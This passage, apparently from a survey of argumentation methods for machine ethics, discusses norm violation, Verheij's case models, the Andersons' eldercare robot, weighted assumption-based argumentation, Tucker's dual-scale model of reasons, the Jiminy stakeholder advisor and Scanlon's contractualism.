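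When Hal and Carla both have money, A3 and A5 attack each other. Each argument promotes two values, although the framework's definition allows only one. Both promote L(Carla), so the choice is between F(Carla) and F(Hal), and an impartial Hal has no reason to prefer either.

Hal knows his own finances but not Carla's. He can justify an action only if the arguments support it in every state he might be in, under a single ranking of values. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay, because that is acceptable whether or not Carla could have paid. If he has none, no choice is certain to be right, because taking the insulin is correct if Carla can buy more and incorrect if she can't. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it "excusable", since refusing to take it in both cases would mean ranking Carla's money above his own life.

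Atkinson and Bench-Capon's verdict for an impartial Hal when neither he nor Carla has money is questionable. One person dies whatever Hal does, and when they turn to legislation, they treat the two deaths as equally bad. Yet their impartial Hal has to leave the insulin, because A2 arose as a critical question about A1, so A2 attacks A1 but A1 does not attack A2. With equal values, the attack succeeds and A1 is defeated. But the claims of A1 and A2 are incompatible, so the two arguments should rebut each other. There would then be two preferred extensions, and Hal could defend either choice. Carla's ownership of the insulin may be a good reason to favour her, but property should then be one of the values, so that people can dispute its rank.

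### When the violation wins

In MAPEC, Hal's break-in would be a violation e*, and so a counterargument to the principle that protects Carla's property. In the value-based model, taking the insulin is the claim of A1, an ordinary argument that often wins. A1 is consistent with the insulin being Carla's and with the norm that people should generally leave each other's property alone, so the norm still holds after the breach. The value-based model can also distinguish Hal from a burglar who takes the insulin to sell it. MAPEC's attack formula gives both cases the same form, but in the value-based model the burglar's argument would promote only his own freedom, and an impartial audience would reject it if Carla's life were at risk.

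Bench-Capon and Modgil argue in *When and How to Violate Norms* that artificial agents must sometimes break norms. They criticise two common ways of preventing violations. A designer can make the forbidden action impossible, as bollards keep vehicles out of a park. But if someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. A designer can instead give the agent rules, perhaps with penalties for breaking them. But the rules will have gaps, and the penalties discourage violations that would be right.

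Their main example is a car that meets a stationary obstacle in a country where people drive on the left. The car and any oncoming vehicle can each continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. If the car continues or only slows down, it hits the obstacle. If it stops, everyone is safe but it makes no progress. If a vehicle is coming the other way, changing lane risks a head-on collision, so most drivers would wait. If the road is clear, the car can change lane safely and make progress. Mounting the pavement would also get the car past the obstacle but could injure pedestrians. The agent therefore has to decide whether to break the rule and how.

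Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately count this as a violation, although traffic law usually allows for obstacles and so might treat it as an exception. They do so because lawmakers cannot list every exception in advance, and an agent will eventually meet one they missed.

They set several conditions for an agent that may break norms. It must be able to reason about what to do without the norms, which means knowing how its actions affect values in the current situation. Its values and their order must also be acceptable. In particular, it may not rank its own lesser values above other people's more important ones, which rules out the selfish order in the table. They regard a software agent as a proxy for a person, so its values are that person's.

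Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving the order of values from court decisions and from stories such as fables, which often teach that one value outranks another. They don't recommend data mining, because it finds common patterns and an agent needs guidance most in exceptional cases. However, courts are an uneven source. As they note, Victorian England transported people for stealing food, and an agent that learned its values from those courts might let Hal die.

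Even a good ranking of values can give a bad result if the agent describes its options badly. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the fable in which an ant refuses food to a grasshopper who sang all summer. If the ant describes refusing as promoting its own pleasure and giving as protecting the grasshopper's life, it must give. If it describes refusing as promoting justice and giving as promoting compassion, it may refuse, even though the grasshopper still starves. An agent that can choose its own descriptions can therefore justify breaking a rule without changing its ranking. This is a strong reason to keep some prohibitions strict, and to let people inspect the descriptions wherever the agent may break a rule.

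### Duties that arise after a breach

Hal's duty to compensate Carla arises only once he has taken her insulin. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies when someone has acted against another duty.

An attack relation cannot express this. The duty not to take the insulin is compatible with the duty to pay for it afterwards, so neither should attack the other. Yet in Bench-Capon's two-value version, b attacks a. An audience that puts property first accepts b and rejects a, so it holds that Hal may not take the insulin without paying. The framework doesn't show what he owes if he takes it anyway, though he surely owes at least as much as someone who took it with good reason.

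Standard deontic logic has a similar difficulty because it derives duties from what happens in ideal situations. If taking the insulin is wrong, Hal doesn't take it in any ideal situation, so he has nothing to compensate Carla for. "Hal ought to compensate Carla" is then false, even after he has taken the insulin. A logic for such duties has to compare the situations that are still possible after the rule has been broken.

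The transition model does this in part, because compensation becomes possible only after the taking. But its states record who has insulin, who has money and who is alive, and contain no history. Suppose Hal has both insulin and money, and Carla, who has no money, loses her insulin in an accident. This is state q₈, which also results when Hal takes her insulin in q₂. In both cases, the argument for paying is that Carla will otherwise die. But Hal owes her something for what he did only in the second case. In *Rules are Made to be Broken*, Bench-Capon and Modgil mention a related gap when they say that representing repentance would require states that record histories. In *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, Oren builds obligations, prohibitions and their violation into the same kind of transition system.

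The missing history also affects Atkinson and Bench-Capon's discussion of legislation. One law they consider forbids Hal to take the insulin unless he pays. If Hal is penniless and Carla is not, he dies under this law even though she could have bought more. Another law lets him take it but requires him to compensate her if he can. This answers Christie, since it excuses the poor without excusing everyone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that when both have money, this law favours Carla by determining who ends up with it, though they accept that a legislature might tolerate this to prevent selfishness. If the states recorded that Hal took the insulin from Carla, the law would be easier to defend, because he, not she, caused the loss.

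### Ranking whole cases

Verheij (2016), in *Arguments for Ethical Systems Design*, uses values to rank complete descriptions of a situation, including what people do in it. His case model is a pair (C, ≥), where C is a finite set of consistent and mutually incompatible cases and ≥ ranks them all, with ties allowed. For an argument from premises φ to a conclusion ψ, he defines three properties:

- The argument is coherent if some case in C implies both φ and ψ.
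- It is conclusive if it is coherent and every case that implies φ also implies ψ.
- It is presumptively valid if a case that implies both φ and ψ ranks at least as high as every case that implies φ.

In one example, Verheij ranks three cases. In the top case, a driver continues as normal. In the second, there is a risk of collision and the driver stops abruptly. In the third, there is a risk of collision with someone close behind, and the driver brakes carefully. Given only the risk, the presumptive conclusion is that the driver should stop abruptly. If someone is also close behind, only the third case fits, so the driver should brake carefully. The conclusion changes even though no argument has attacked another.

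Verheij does not discuss Hal, but his definitions can express the duty to compensate. Suppose that Hal has money, Carla has none, and a designer ranks these cases:

| Rank | Does Hal need insulin urgently? | Does he take Carla's? | Does he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 (tie) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 (tie) | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | No |

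With no premises, the first case is best, so Hal should leave the insulin alone. If he needs it urgently, the second case is best, so he should take it and pay. If he takes it without needing it, the third is the best remaining case, so he should still pay. The attack relation could not express this last duty, which holds alongside the general rule against taking.

One weakness is that Verheij's ranking has two meanings. When he compares drivers who prefer speed with drivers who prefer safety, a higher-ranked case is a better one. In another example about speed limits, he ranks residential areas lower to suggest that they are exceptional. An agent that confused the two meanings might decide whether Hal should pay based on whether people usually do.

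Ranking whole cases also takes more work and doesn't show the reasons for the ranking. In a value-based framework, putting life above property settles every conflict between the two. In a case model, the designer has to rank each case, and there would be many more than six if Carla's finances could vary. Someone who thinks Hal should have left the insulin alone can see that the designer ranked the second case above the one where he does, but not whether the reason was Hal's life, Carla's life or the payment. Verheij leaves reasoning about the values themselves out of this model.

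## Weighing duties: an eldercare robot

Verheij's method requires ranking every case by hand, which is impractical for a machine that works all day in someone's home. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson instead asked ethicists to judge pairs of actions and had a program find a general principle that fits the judgements. Their value-driven agent uses this principle to decide what to do next. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report building it into both a simulated and a real robot.

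The original agent could choose an action but not explain its choice. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) addressed this by reconstructing the agent's decisions as arguments.

### From judgements to a principle

The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, or engage a patient who has been still for too long. It can also warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for a task. Each action gets a score on each of seven duties, from −2 (violates the duty a lot) to 2 (satisfies it a lot). The scores come from a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about what the robot perceives. A program built the tree from examples supplied by the project's ethicist.

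Suppose the patient's medication is due, the robot has given a reminder, and the patient has refused. The robot's battery is full. The table omits two duties, avoiding non-interaction and preventing immobility, because every action scores 0 on them here.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
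| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle consists of ten alternative clauses, u₁ to u₁₀, and each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty. To compare two actions, the agent subtracts the scores of one from those of the other. It prefers the first action if the differences reach all the minimums in at least one clause. Four of the clauses are enough to follow what happens here:

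| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₄ | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₅ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₇ | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| u₉ | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Subtracting the scores for notifying from those for warning gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which satisfies u₅. Warning minus waiting gives (0, 1, 2, −2, −1) and warning minus charging gives (0, −1, 2, 0, −1), both of which satisfy u₇. No clause ranks any other action above warning, so the robot warns the patient. The full order is warn, notify, wait, charge, engage, remind.

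Anderson and Anderson developed GenEth, the program that finds such principles through a dialogue with ethicists. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. GenEth starts with every minimum as low as possible, so that any action would count as better than any other. It then raises selected minimums until the principle matches the ethicists' judgements on every training case. Anderson and Anderson checked the results with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the system's judgements with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, about 88 per cent.

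The principle takes account of how much an action satisfies or violates a duty, unlike the aircraft's ordering by worst breach. Under u₉, for example, a gain of three points in readiness can justify losing up to two points of good to the patient. Under u₇, even a small reduction in harm can outweigh any loss of autonomy, because its minimum of −4 for autonomy is the largest gap the scale allows. If the decision tree had scored notifying at 2 for minimising harm, the robot would have notified the overseer without warning the patient.

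### Turning the choice into arguments

Liao and colleagues use assumption-based argumentation, which builds arguments from rules and from assumptions that stand until something defeats them. A framework is a tuple ⟨L, R, A, ‾⟩:

- L is a language, which supplies the sentences.
- R is a set of rules of the form σ₀ ← σ₁, …, σₘ, meaning that σ₀ follows from σ₁ to σₘ.
- A ⊆ L is the set of assumptions.
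- The bar, ‾, assigns each assumption a contrary, the sentence that counts against it.

An argument T ⊢ σ derives the claim σ from the assumptions in T. It attacks another argument if σ is the contrary of an assumption the other argument uses. Every attack is therefore an undermining attack. A designer who wants to allow an undercut has to add an assumption that the warrant's exception does not hold. The delivery robot's argument B could use the rule "stop ← fallen, unattended", with "unattended" as an assumption and "attended" as its contrary. The nurse's arrival would then give an argument for "attended", which attacks B.

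For the eldercare robot, the assumption v(warn) means the scores for warning are acceptable, and its contrary is ¬v(warn). An action rule derives an action from its acceptable scores, as in "warn ← v(warn)". A principle rule states that one action beats another, as in "¬v(charge) ← u₇, v(warn)". Liao and colleagues write action rules only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, so there is no argument for reminding or engaging, which leaves ten arguments.

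| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| X₁: {v(charge)} ⊢ charge | None |
| X₂: {v(warn)} ⊢ warn | None |
| X₃: {v(notify)} ⊢ notify | None |
| X₄: {v(wait)} ⊢ wait | None |
| X₅: {u₇, v(warn)} ⊢ ¬v(charge) | X₁ |
| X₆: {u₇, v(notify)} ⊢ ¬v(charge) | X₁ |
| X₇: {u₄, v(wait)} ⊢ ¬v(charge) | X₁ |
| X₈: {u₅, v(warn)} ⊢ ¬v(notify) | X₃, X₆, X₁₀ |
| X₉: {u₇, v(warn)} ⊢ ¬v(wait) | X₄, X₇ |
| X₁₀: {u₇, v(notify)} ⊢ ¬v(wait) | X₄, X₇ |

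No argument concludes ¬v(warn), so nothing attacks the four arguments that rest on v(warn). In Dung's terms, F(∅) = {X₂, X₅, X₈, X₉}. These four attack all the others, so applying F again adds nothing, and the set is the grounded extension. The only action it supports is warning the patient.

Liao and colleagues prove that this correspondence is general. An action can come first in the agent's ordering if and only if at least one extension accepts the argument for it. When only one action can come first, the framework has a single complete extension (an admissible set that contains every argument it defends), which is also the grounded extension.

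### Does the argument explain the choice?

If the patient asks why the robot didn't go to charge itself, the robot can cite X₅. Warning would prevent some harm, and under u₇ that outweighs some readiness, even with some loss of autonomy. Both actions score −1 for doing good, so that duty makes no difference. This explanation is more informative than each action's position in a list because it identifies the duties that decided the comparison.

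The reason for warning depends on which alternative the patient asks about. Warning and notifying prevent the same amount of harm, but warning intrudes less on autonomy, so autonomy explains why the robot chose to warn rather than notify. For this comparison, Liao and colleagues cite clause u₅, which favours warning simply because it is no worse than notifying on any duty. Another clause, u₃, also favours warning and would give the patient a better explanation, because it requires a gain of at least one point in autonomy.

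But the argument largely restates a ranking. The agent has already compared the actions when it writes the principle rules, and the correspondence result guarantees that the arguments will match the ordering. For simplicity, Liao and colleagues also treat only the scores as assumptions, so nobody can attack u₇ itself. A patient who objects to letting a little harm outweigh any amount of autonomy has no way to raise that objection.

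The scores need explaining too. For doing good, the decision tree gives waiting for a task a score of 1 and warning a score of −1, which is surprising when the patient has just refused medication. The patient can see these numbers but not the reasons for them. The robot also can't point to the cases behind u₇, because Liao and colleagues leave the link between the principle and its training cases to future work. In Toulmin's terms, the robot can state its warrant but not the backing for it. If it could show that ethicists had put preventing harm first in a similar case, the patient could argue that the cases differ.

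Argumentation contributes more when the robot is unsure of the facts. In another of Liao and colleagues' examples, the robot's sensors report that its battery is full, low and faulty. Under the rules, a low battery is not full, and a full battery is not low unless it is faulty. The fault defeats the argument that the battery is not low, so the robot accepts that it is low. The decision tree then raises the readiness score for charging from 1 to 2.

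Warning is still the preferred action, but the ranking of the actions below it changes. Subtracting waiting's values from charging's now gives (0, 3, 0, −2, 0), which satisfies u₉, while waiting still attacks charging under u₄. By Liao and colleagues' definition, there should be an additional rule under which charging attacks waiting, although they say that the rules stay the same. The two actions therefore attack each other, and neither is preferable to the other.

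The arguments can also reveal that there is no ranking to restate. Suppose three invented actions all prevent some harm and differ only in readiness and good:

| Action | Readiness | Good | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2 | 1 | Q, under u₄ |
| Q | 0 | 0 | R, under u₄ |
| R | 2 | −1 | P, under u₉ |

None of the ten clauses reverses any of these results, so the published principle prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. A sorting program would still put one of the three first, perhaps because of the order in which it received them. In the argumentation framework, each action's scores come under attack and no set of arguments can defend itself, so the robot accepts none of the actions. The proof of the correspondence result assumes that the first action in the list is at least as good as every other, which is not true here. The decision tree may never produce these scores, but a designer could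 use the framework to check before the robot works with patients.

### Putting weights on the facts

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the method for people, such as nurses, who may want to know how serious a conflict is before deciding what to do about it. Its assumptions are ethical principles, which have no adjustable weights. The facts of the situation have weights, and each attack gets its strength from the facts it relies on.

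Formally, they add two components to get ⟨L, R, A, ‾, S, w⟩. The function w gives sentences their weights. S contains the possible weights and two operations, ⊗ and ⊕. The weight of an attack by x on y is

w(x, y) = ⊗ of w(φ), for every φ on the right-hand side of a rule used in x

In the implementation, ⊗ takes the minimum, so an attack is only as strong as the weakest fact behind it. Assumptions have infinite weight, so they never lower the minimum. A user can also set a budget β for how much conflict to tolerate, and the program may discard attacks whose combined weight is at most β. The other operation, ⊕, combines these weights by taking the maximum, so discarding ten attacks of weight 7 requires the same budget as discarding one.

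In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The principles are respect for autonomy and beneficence, which means acting for the patient's good. The risk of physical harm has weight 7, and the refusal has weight 9. There are four main rules:

- give ← risk, beneficence
- withhold ← refusal, autonomy
- not-autonomy ← give, refusal
- not-beneficence ← withhold, risk

Giving the medicine has weight 7 because of the risk, and withholding it has weight 9 because of the refusal. Each principle leads to an action that attacks the other principle. Both attacks depend on the risk and the refusal, so each takes the smaller of the two weights, min(7, 9) = 7.

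A budget of 0 gives two stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets that attack everything outside them. One keeps beneficence and gives the medicine, and the other keeps autonomy and withholds it. With a budget of 7, the program can discard both attacks and keep both principles. This third extension supports giving and withholding the medicine at once, so it can't serve as a plan, but it allows the two to be compared. The comparison is 7 against 9, and Baldi and colleagues conclude that withholding is "slightly" recommended. A human operator can overrule this recommendation. If the patient had not refused, the principles would agree and the robot would give the medicine.

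This recommendation depends on the exact level of risk. A separate system is supposed to calculate the risk from ratings of the patient's condition, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 0.7 for a patient rated 0.9 for severity of condition and 0.8 for reduced mental capacity, but earlier in the paper they give the risk for these ratings as 95 per cent. With that figure, giving the medicine would outweigh withholding it by 0.95 to 0.9, and the recommendation would be reversed.

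Reduced mental capacity also affects the result only by raising the risk. The refusal keeps its full weight of 9 however confused the patient is, whereas in the program for Mrs A., doubt about her capacity defeated her refusal. A designer could fix this with another rule.

Baldi and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking the principles in advance, but comparing 7 with 9 reintroduces a ranking. The comparison assumes that risk and reluctance can be measured against each other, and that a point of one is worth exactly as much as a point of the other. Someone who thinks a refusal should count double would have to change the scale for refusals, and the change would look like a correction of fact.

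People also find it hard to supply such numbers. In *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, Oren and Yun (2025) note that people often confuse an argument's initial weight with how acceptable it is once other arguments are taken into account. A nurse might give the refusal a 5 because she is already thinking about the risk, and the program would count the risk twice. Oren and Yun propose asking people for a range of acceptability for each argument and working backwards to the initial weights that could produce it.

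Baldi and colleagues implemented their method in clingo, a program that lists every solution to a set of logical constraints. Clingo works with whole numbers, so 0.7 becomes 7. Their code is public, but they have not yet proved that it computes the intended extensions, and they leave realistic cases such as medical triage to later work.

### When more than one option is permissible

A slight recommendation to withhold the medicine leaves open whether giving it would be wrong or merely second best. The philosopher Chris Tucker (2020) argues in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons* that a single pair of scales cannot represent every such distinction, because reasons have two kinds of weight. Justifying weight is how strongly a reason pushes an action towards being permissible, and requiring weight is how strongly it pushes the alternative towards being impermissible.

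In *The Weight of Reasons*, Tucker gives the example of someone who could spend money on a nice dinner or do more good by donating it to an effective charity. Both are permissible. The pleasure of the dinner counts strongly towards making it permissible to eat out but only weakly towards making it obligatory. If each reason had only one weight, the reasons for the dinner and the donation would have to be exactly equal in weight for both to be permissible, and adding a penny to the donation would make it obligatory.

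Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, turn this account into an argumentation framework. Let J(a, b) be the total justifying weight of the reasons for option a when the alternative is b, and let R(a, b) be their total requiring weight. Then a is permissible relative to b when

J(a, b) ≥ R(b, a)

An option is permissible overall if it is permissible relative to every alternative. Tucker compares this to a tournament.

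Yu and colleagues take an example and its weights from Tucker. A child is trapped in a burning building, and an onlooker can rescue the child and be severely burned, stand by and watch, or go to a café to keep a promise to meet a friend.

| Comparison | Justifying and requiring weights | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Café and standing by | Café 25 and 25, standing by 0 and 0 | Café only |
| Rescue and standing by | Rescue 100 and 100, standing by 500 and 0 | Both |
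| Café and rescue | Café 525 and 25, rescue 100 and 100 | Both |

Avoiding burns adds 500 to justifying weight and nothing to requiring weight, so it makes staying out of the fire permissible but not obligatory. It counts only when an option is compared with the rescue, because the other two options involve no burns. The onlooker may rescue the child or go to the café, but may not stand and watch, because that would break the promise without justification.

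No single ranking gives these verdicts. If two options are both permissible only when they are tied, then the rescue is tied with both standing by and the café. Those two must then be tied with each other, but the café beats standing by.

In the framework, each option is an argument, and option A attacks option B when B is not permissible relative to A. The only attack here is from the café option on standing by. Yu and colleagues prove that the options Tucker's tournament permits are exactly those that nothing attacks. Like the eldercare robot's arguments, these attacks come from comparisons that someone has already made. The options also aren't divided into claim, data and warrant, so a person who wants to dispute a reason has to examine the weights.

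Unlike Dung's rule, Yu and colleagues' rule never reinstates an option that has lost a comparison. Suppose that standing by beats getting in the firefighters' way, but the designer forgot to compare getting in the way with going to the café. Under Dung's grounded rule, going to the café defeats standing by and so reinstates getting in the way. Under Tucker's rule, getting in the way stays impermissible because it lost to standing by.

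The two rules agree if, for example, reasons and their weights stay the same in every comparison, and either every reason has more justifying than requiring weight or every reason has equal amounts of both. The framework then has exactly one complete extension, which consists of the unattacked options. The fire example doesn't meet these conditions, because standing by has a justifying weight of 500 in one comparison and 0 in another, but both rules still give the same result.

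The framework also distinguishes a free choice from a dilemma, whereas a ranking would show both as ties. Suppose a robot has made two incompatible promises, each with a requiring weight of 10 and a justifying weight of 5. Each option's justifying weight is less than the other's requiring weight, so the options attack each other and neither is permissible. If the requiring weights were 5 and the justifying weights 10, neither option would attack the other and both would be permissible. In the first case, the robot might owe someone an apology for breaking a promise, but in the second it could choose either option without doing anything wrong.

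When several options are permissible, the robot still has to pick one. Yu and colleagues suggest preferring a to b when

J(a, b) − R(b, a) ≥ J(b, a) − R(a, b)

They apply this to a judge deciding which parent should have custody of a child. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the better schools near the mother have weights of 6 and 2. Both choices are permissible, but the father scores higher, with 7 − 2 = 5 against the mother's 6 − 3 = 3. Yu and colleagues stress that the numbers are only illustrative, and they don't claim that Tucker's ethics applies to law.

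The same rule gives a bad answer in the fire case. Going to the café scores 525 − 100 = 425 and the rescue scores 100 − 25 = 75, so the rule ranks meeting a friend above saving a child. In the custody case, all the weights concern what is good for the child, whereas here the café's lead comes almost entirely from the onlooker's own interest in avoiding burns. That interest excuses the onlooker from the rescue but doesn't make going to the café the better act. A designer who wants the robot to choose the morally best of the permissible options needs a separate measure of which is better.

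A robot should also not inherit the human onlooker's weights. If damage to a replaceable machine has a justifying weight of 20 instead of 500, the justifying weight is 20 for standing by and 45 for going to the café. Both are below the rescue's requiring weight of 100, so both options are now impermissible and the robot has to rescue the child.

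## Arguments from several people: a home advisor and a question of disclosure

Tucker's weights for the fire come from a single source, so nobody in the example disputes how much a burn or a promise counts. A device in a shared home affects several people, who may disagree about the weights and about which considerations matter. A designer can let each of them supply arguments, but must then decide what the device does when the arguments conflict.

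Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, propose a component that does this for devices such as smart speakers, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The device's stakeholders, who may be people or institutions, cannot be on call for every decision, so Jiminy stores a model of each one's norms. It builds arguments from the norms that apply and passes a recommendation to the device. If no norms apply, the device carries on as programmed. Liao and colleagues reject both majority voting and any fixed order in which one stakeholder, such as the law, always wins.

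### How norms become arguments

Jiminy uses three kinds of norm. A regulative norm imposes a duty, such as protecting users' privacy. A constitutive norm defines what counts as what. For example, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. A permissive norm makes an exception to a duty. For example, a professional may break a client's confidence if the client is a danger to someone.

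An argument starts from observed facts, applies any constitutive norms that fit, and can then end in a duty or a permission. The facts are the argument's data, and the norms are its warrants. A duty is never a premise for a further step, so Jiminy cannot infer from a company's duty to register in Norway that it does business there.

Observed facts outrank classifications, and both outrank duties. Permissions also outrank duties, since otherwise they could not create exceptions to them. Any two duties have equal priority, so the arguments for them defeat each other if the system lists each duty as contrary to the other.

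Under this order, a fact that contradicts a duty defeats the argument for the duty. This resembles MAPEC, where a violation attacks the principle it breaks, but Liao and colleagues interpret the defeat more modestly. They write that the duty may remain in force but can no longer prompt immediate action. Once the delivery robot has driven past the visitor, for example, it can no longer act on the duty to stop, though it has still broken the norm.

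### Three steps for a smart speaker

Their main example is a smart speaker that collects its users' data and has picked up signs of a future event that could kill many people. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders are the law, the user and the manufacturer.

| Argument | Source of the norm | Fact | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Law | The manufacturer made the speaker | The speaker should comply with the law |
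| U1 | User | The speaker collects data | It should protect users' privacy |
| U2 | User | It has found a threat | It should report the threat |
| M1 | Manufacturer | It has found a threat | It should collect data without permission |
| M2 | Manufacturer | The manufacturer is registered in Norway | The manufacturer does business in Norway |

Another of the law's norms requires companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The law's norms alone yield no argument about the GDPR, because they don't establish that the manufacturer does business in Norway.

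Jiminy first evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately. The user's two norms conflict, and U1 defeats U2 because the system lists protecting privacy as contrary to reporting, but not the reverse. That leaves one duty per stakeholder: to comply with the law, to protect privacy and to collect data without permission. These duties all conflict with one another, so Jiminy takes up to three more steps.

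| Step | Change to the framework | Duties in each preferred extension |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the stakeholders' arguments | Adds attacks between them | Collect and report, or protect privacy |
| Combine their norms | Adds arguments | Comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR, or collect and report, or protect privacy and follow the GDPR |
| Let context decide who prevails | Revises the attacks | Comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR |

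The paper's abstract mentions adding arguments before adding attacks, but the example and the paper's summary follow the order in the table.

In the first step, U1 and L1 attack each other, as do U1 and M1. M1 also attacks L1, which doesn't attack it back. Therefore, either M1 and U2 can stand together, because M1 defeats U2's only attacker, or U1 can stand without them. L1 is in neither set.

The second step lets one argument draw on several stakeholders' norms. M2 supplies the premise that the law's second norm lacked, and the two combine into a new argument, G: the manufacturer is registered in Norway, so it does business there, so the speaker should comply with the GDPR. G and M1 defeat each other, so G can defend L1 against M1. This brings back the conflict between the law and privacy that the first step had resolved. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemma is now worse, because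 the speaker has three options instead of two.

Jiminy applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence only at this point. If a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If the device has found a threat, the law also outranks the user; otherwise, the user outranks the law. The speaker has found a threat, so L1 defeats both U1 and M1. Defeating U1 reinstates U2, so the speaker reports the threat based on the user's own norm.

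Without the threat, the same norms lead to a different recommendation. U2 and M1 no longer have data to support them, the user outranks the law, and U1 defeats L1. The speaker then protects privacy and follows the GDPR.

A stakeholder could try to exploit these rules by describing the situation in its own favour. Suppose a rule gave the user precedence in an emergency, and the user's norms classified the situation as an emergency while the law's did not. The user's precedence would then depend on the disputed classification. Liao and colleagues therefore require Jiminy to settle the classification before anyone's precedence takes effect.

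A designer can also have Jiminy stop before the third step. In a self-driving car, Jiminy could return the best recommendation it has reached by a deadline. In sensitive applications, the stakeholders might agree to accept the first step that resolves every dilemma, so that nobody gets precedence unnecessarily. But combining different stakeholders' norms can reopen a settled conflict, so an early agreement may hold only because Jiminy has not yet combined them.

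### Conflicts that nobody can dispute

The stakeholders write their own norms, but they share one list of what conflicts with what, and Jiminy gives them no way to dispute it. In the speaker example, the list makes collecting data without permission contrary to complying with the law, but not the other way round, which is why L1 cannot be defended against M1 in the first step. If the attack ran both ways, L1 could defend itself, and the first step would already offer complying with the law and reporting as a third option.

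The list also makes complying with the law incompatible with protecting privacy, but complying with the GDPR, a privacy law, is compatible with both. Under the final recommendation, the speaker should therefore obey a privacy law even though the duty to protect privacy is rejected.

Liao and colleagues give a variant in which the second step does resolve the dilemma. They replace the GDPR norm with a permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. They say the permission defeats both U1 and M1, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. It is clear why the permission defeats U1, but much less clear why it defeats M1, since leaving privacy unprotected fits well with collecting data without permission. If M1 survived, it would defeat L1, and the speaker would have to report the threat and collect the data instead of obeying the law.

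The definition used in the third step also has a gap. To compare two arguments, Jiminy removes the stakeholders they share and checks whether those left on one side outrank those left on the other. G draws on the manufacturer and the law, and M1 draws only on the manufacturer. Once the manufacturer is removed, no stakeholder remains for M1, so the condition holds automatically and G wins, even if the context rules rank the manufacturer above the law. The definition could require at least one remaining stakeholder on each side before the ranking applies.

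### Why a stakeholder might say less

Nobody could have built G without M2, so the manufacturer supplied a premise that others used against it. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that builds on Jiminy, Alcaraz (2026) identifies this as a general weakness. Jiminy requires stakeholders to reveal all their norms, but a manufacturer may not want to disclose how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies, and any stakeholder's information may be used against it. Alcaraz concludes that stakeholders have an incentive to disclose very little.

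The user has a similar incentive in the speaker example. U2 is the only argument that requires the speaker to report the threat, because the law's norms require only compliance in general. A user who preferred the speaker to stay silent could leave out the norm about reporting. The recommendation would then be to comply with the law and the GDPR, and the speaker would not report the threat.

A stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may also have an unfair advantage, as noted in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, a paper on an earlier version of the system (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019). Collecting sealed submissions at the same time would reduce this advantage, but people could still leave out norms they expect to count against them.

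### Scanlon's test

Jiminy's third step ranks stakeholders. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) instead compares how much is at stake for each person, without giving anyone precedence. It uses T. M. Scanlon's moral theory to guide the decisions of devices and robots in the home.

Scanlon's theory is a form of contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his central test from 1998, under which an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". The test depends on what people could reasonably reject, which may differ from what they do reject. Someone who rejects every principle that burdens them doesn't make those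 principles wrong by doing so.

Reasons for rejecting a principle must meet three conditions. To illustrate them, suppose one partner has secretly smoked a cigarette, and a home agent that knows must decide whether to tell the other partner.

- A reason must be personal, meaning that it concerns the interests of someone the principle affects. The thought that the world is better with fewer secrets in it does not qualify.
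- It must be individual, so nobody may add up small benefits to several people and present the total as one objection.
- It must be generic, meaning that anyone in the same position could raise it. The smoker can object as a person whose private information someone else would learn, but not on the basis of an unusual personal dislike.

The second condition is the most controversial. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) argues that it causes serious problems when lives are at stake. If a rescuer can save either one person or a larger group, each person has the same objection to being left to die. Comparing these objections one at a time may then require giving both sides an equal chance, so that fewer people survive on average. Parfit also objects that the condition neglects how badly off people are to begin with.

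### From reasons to defeats

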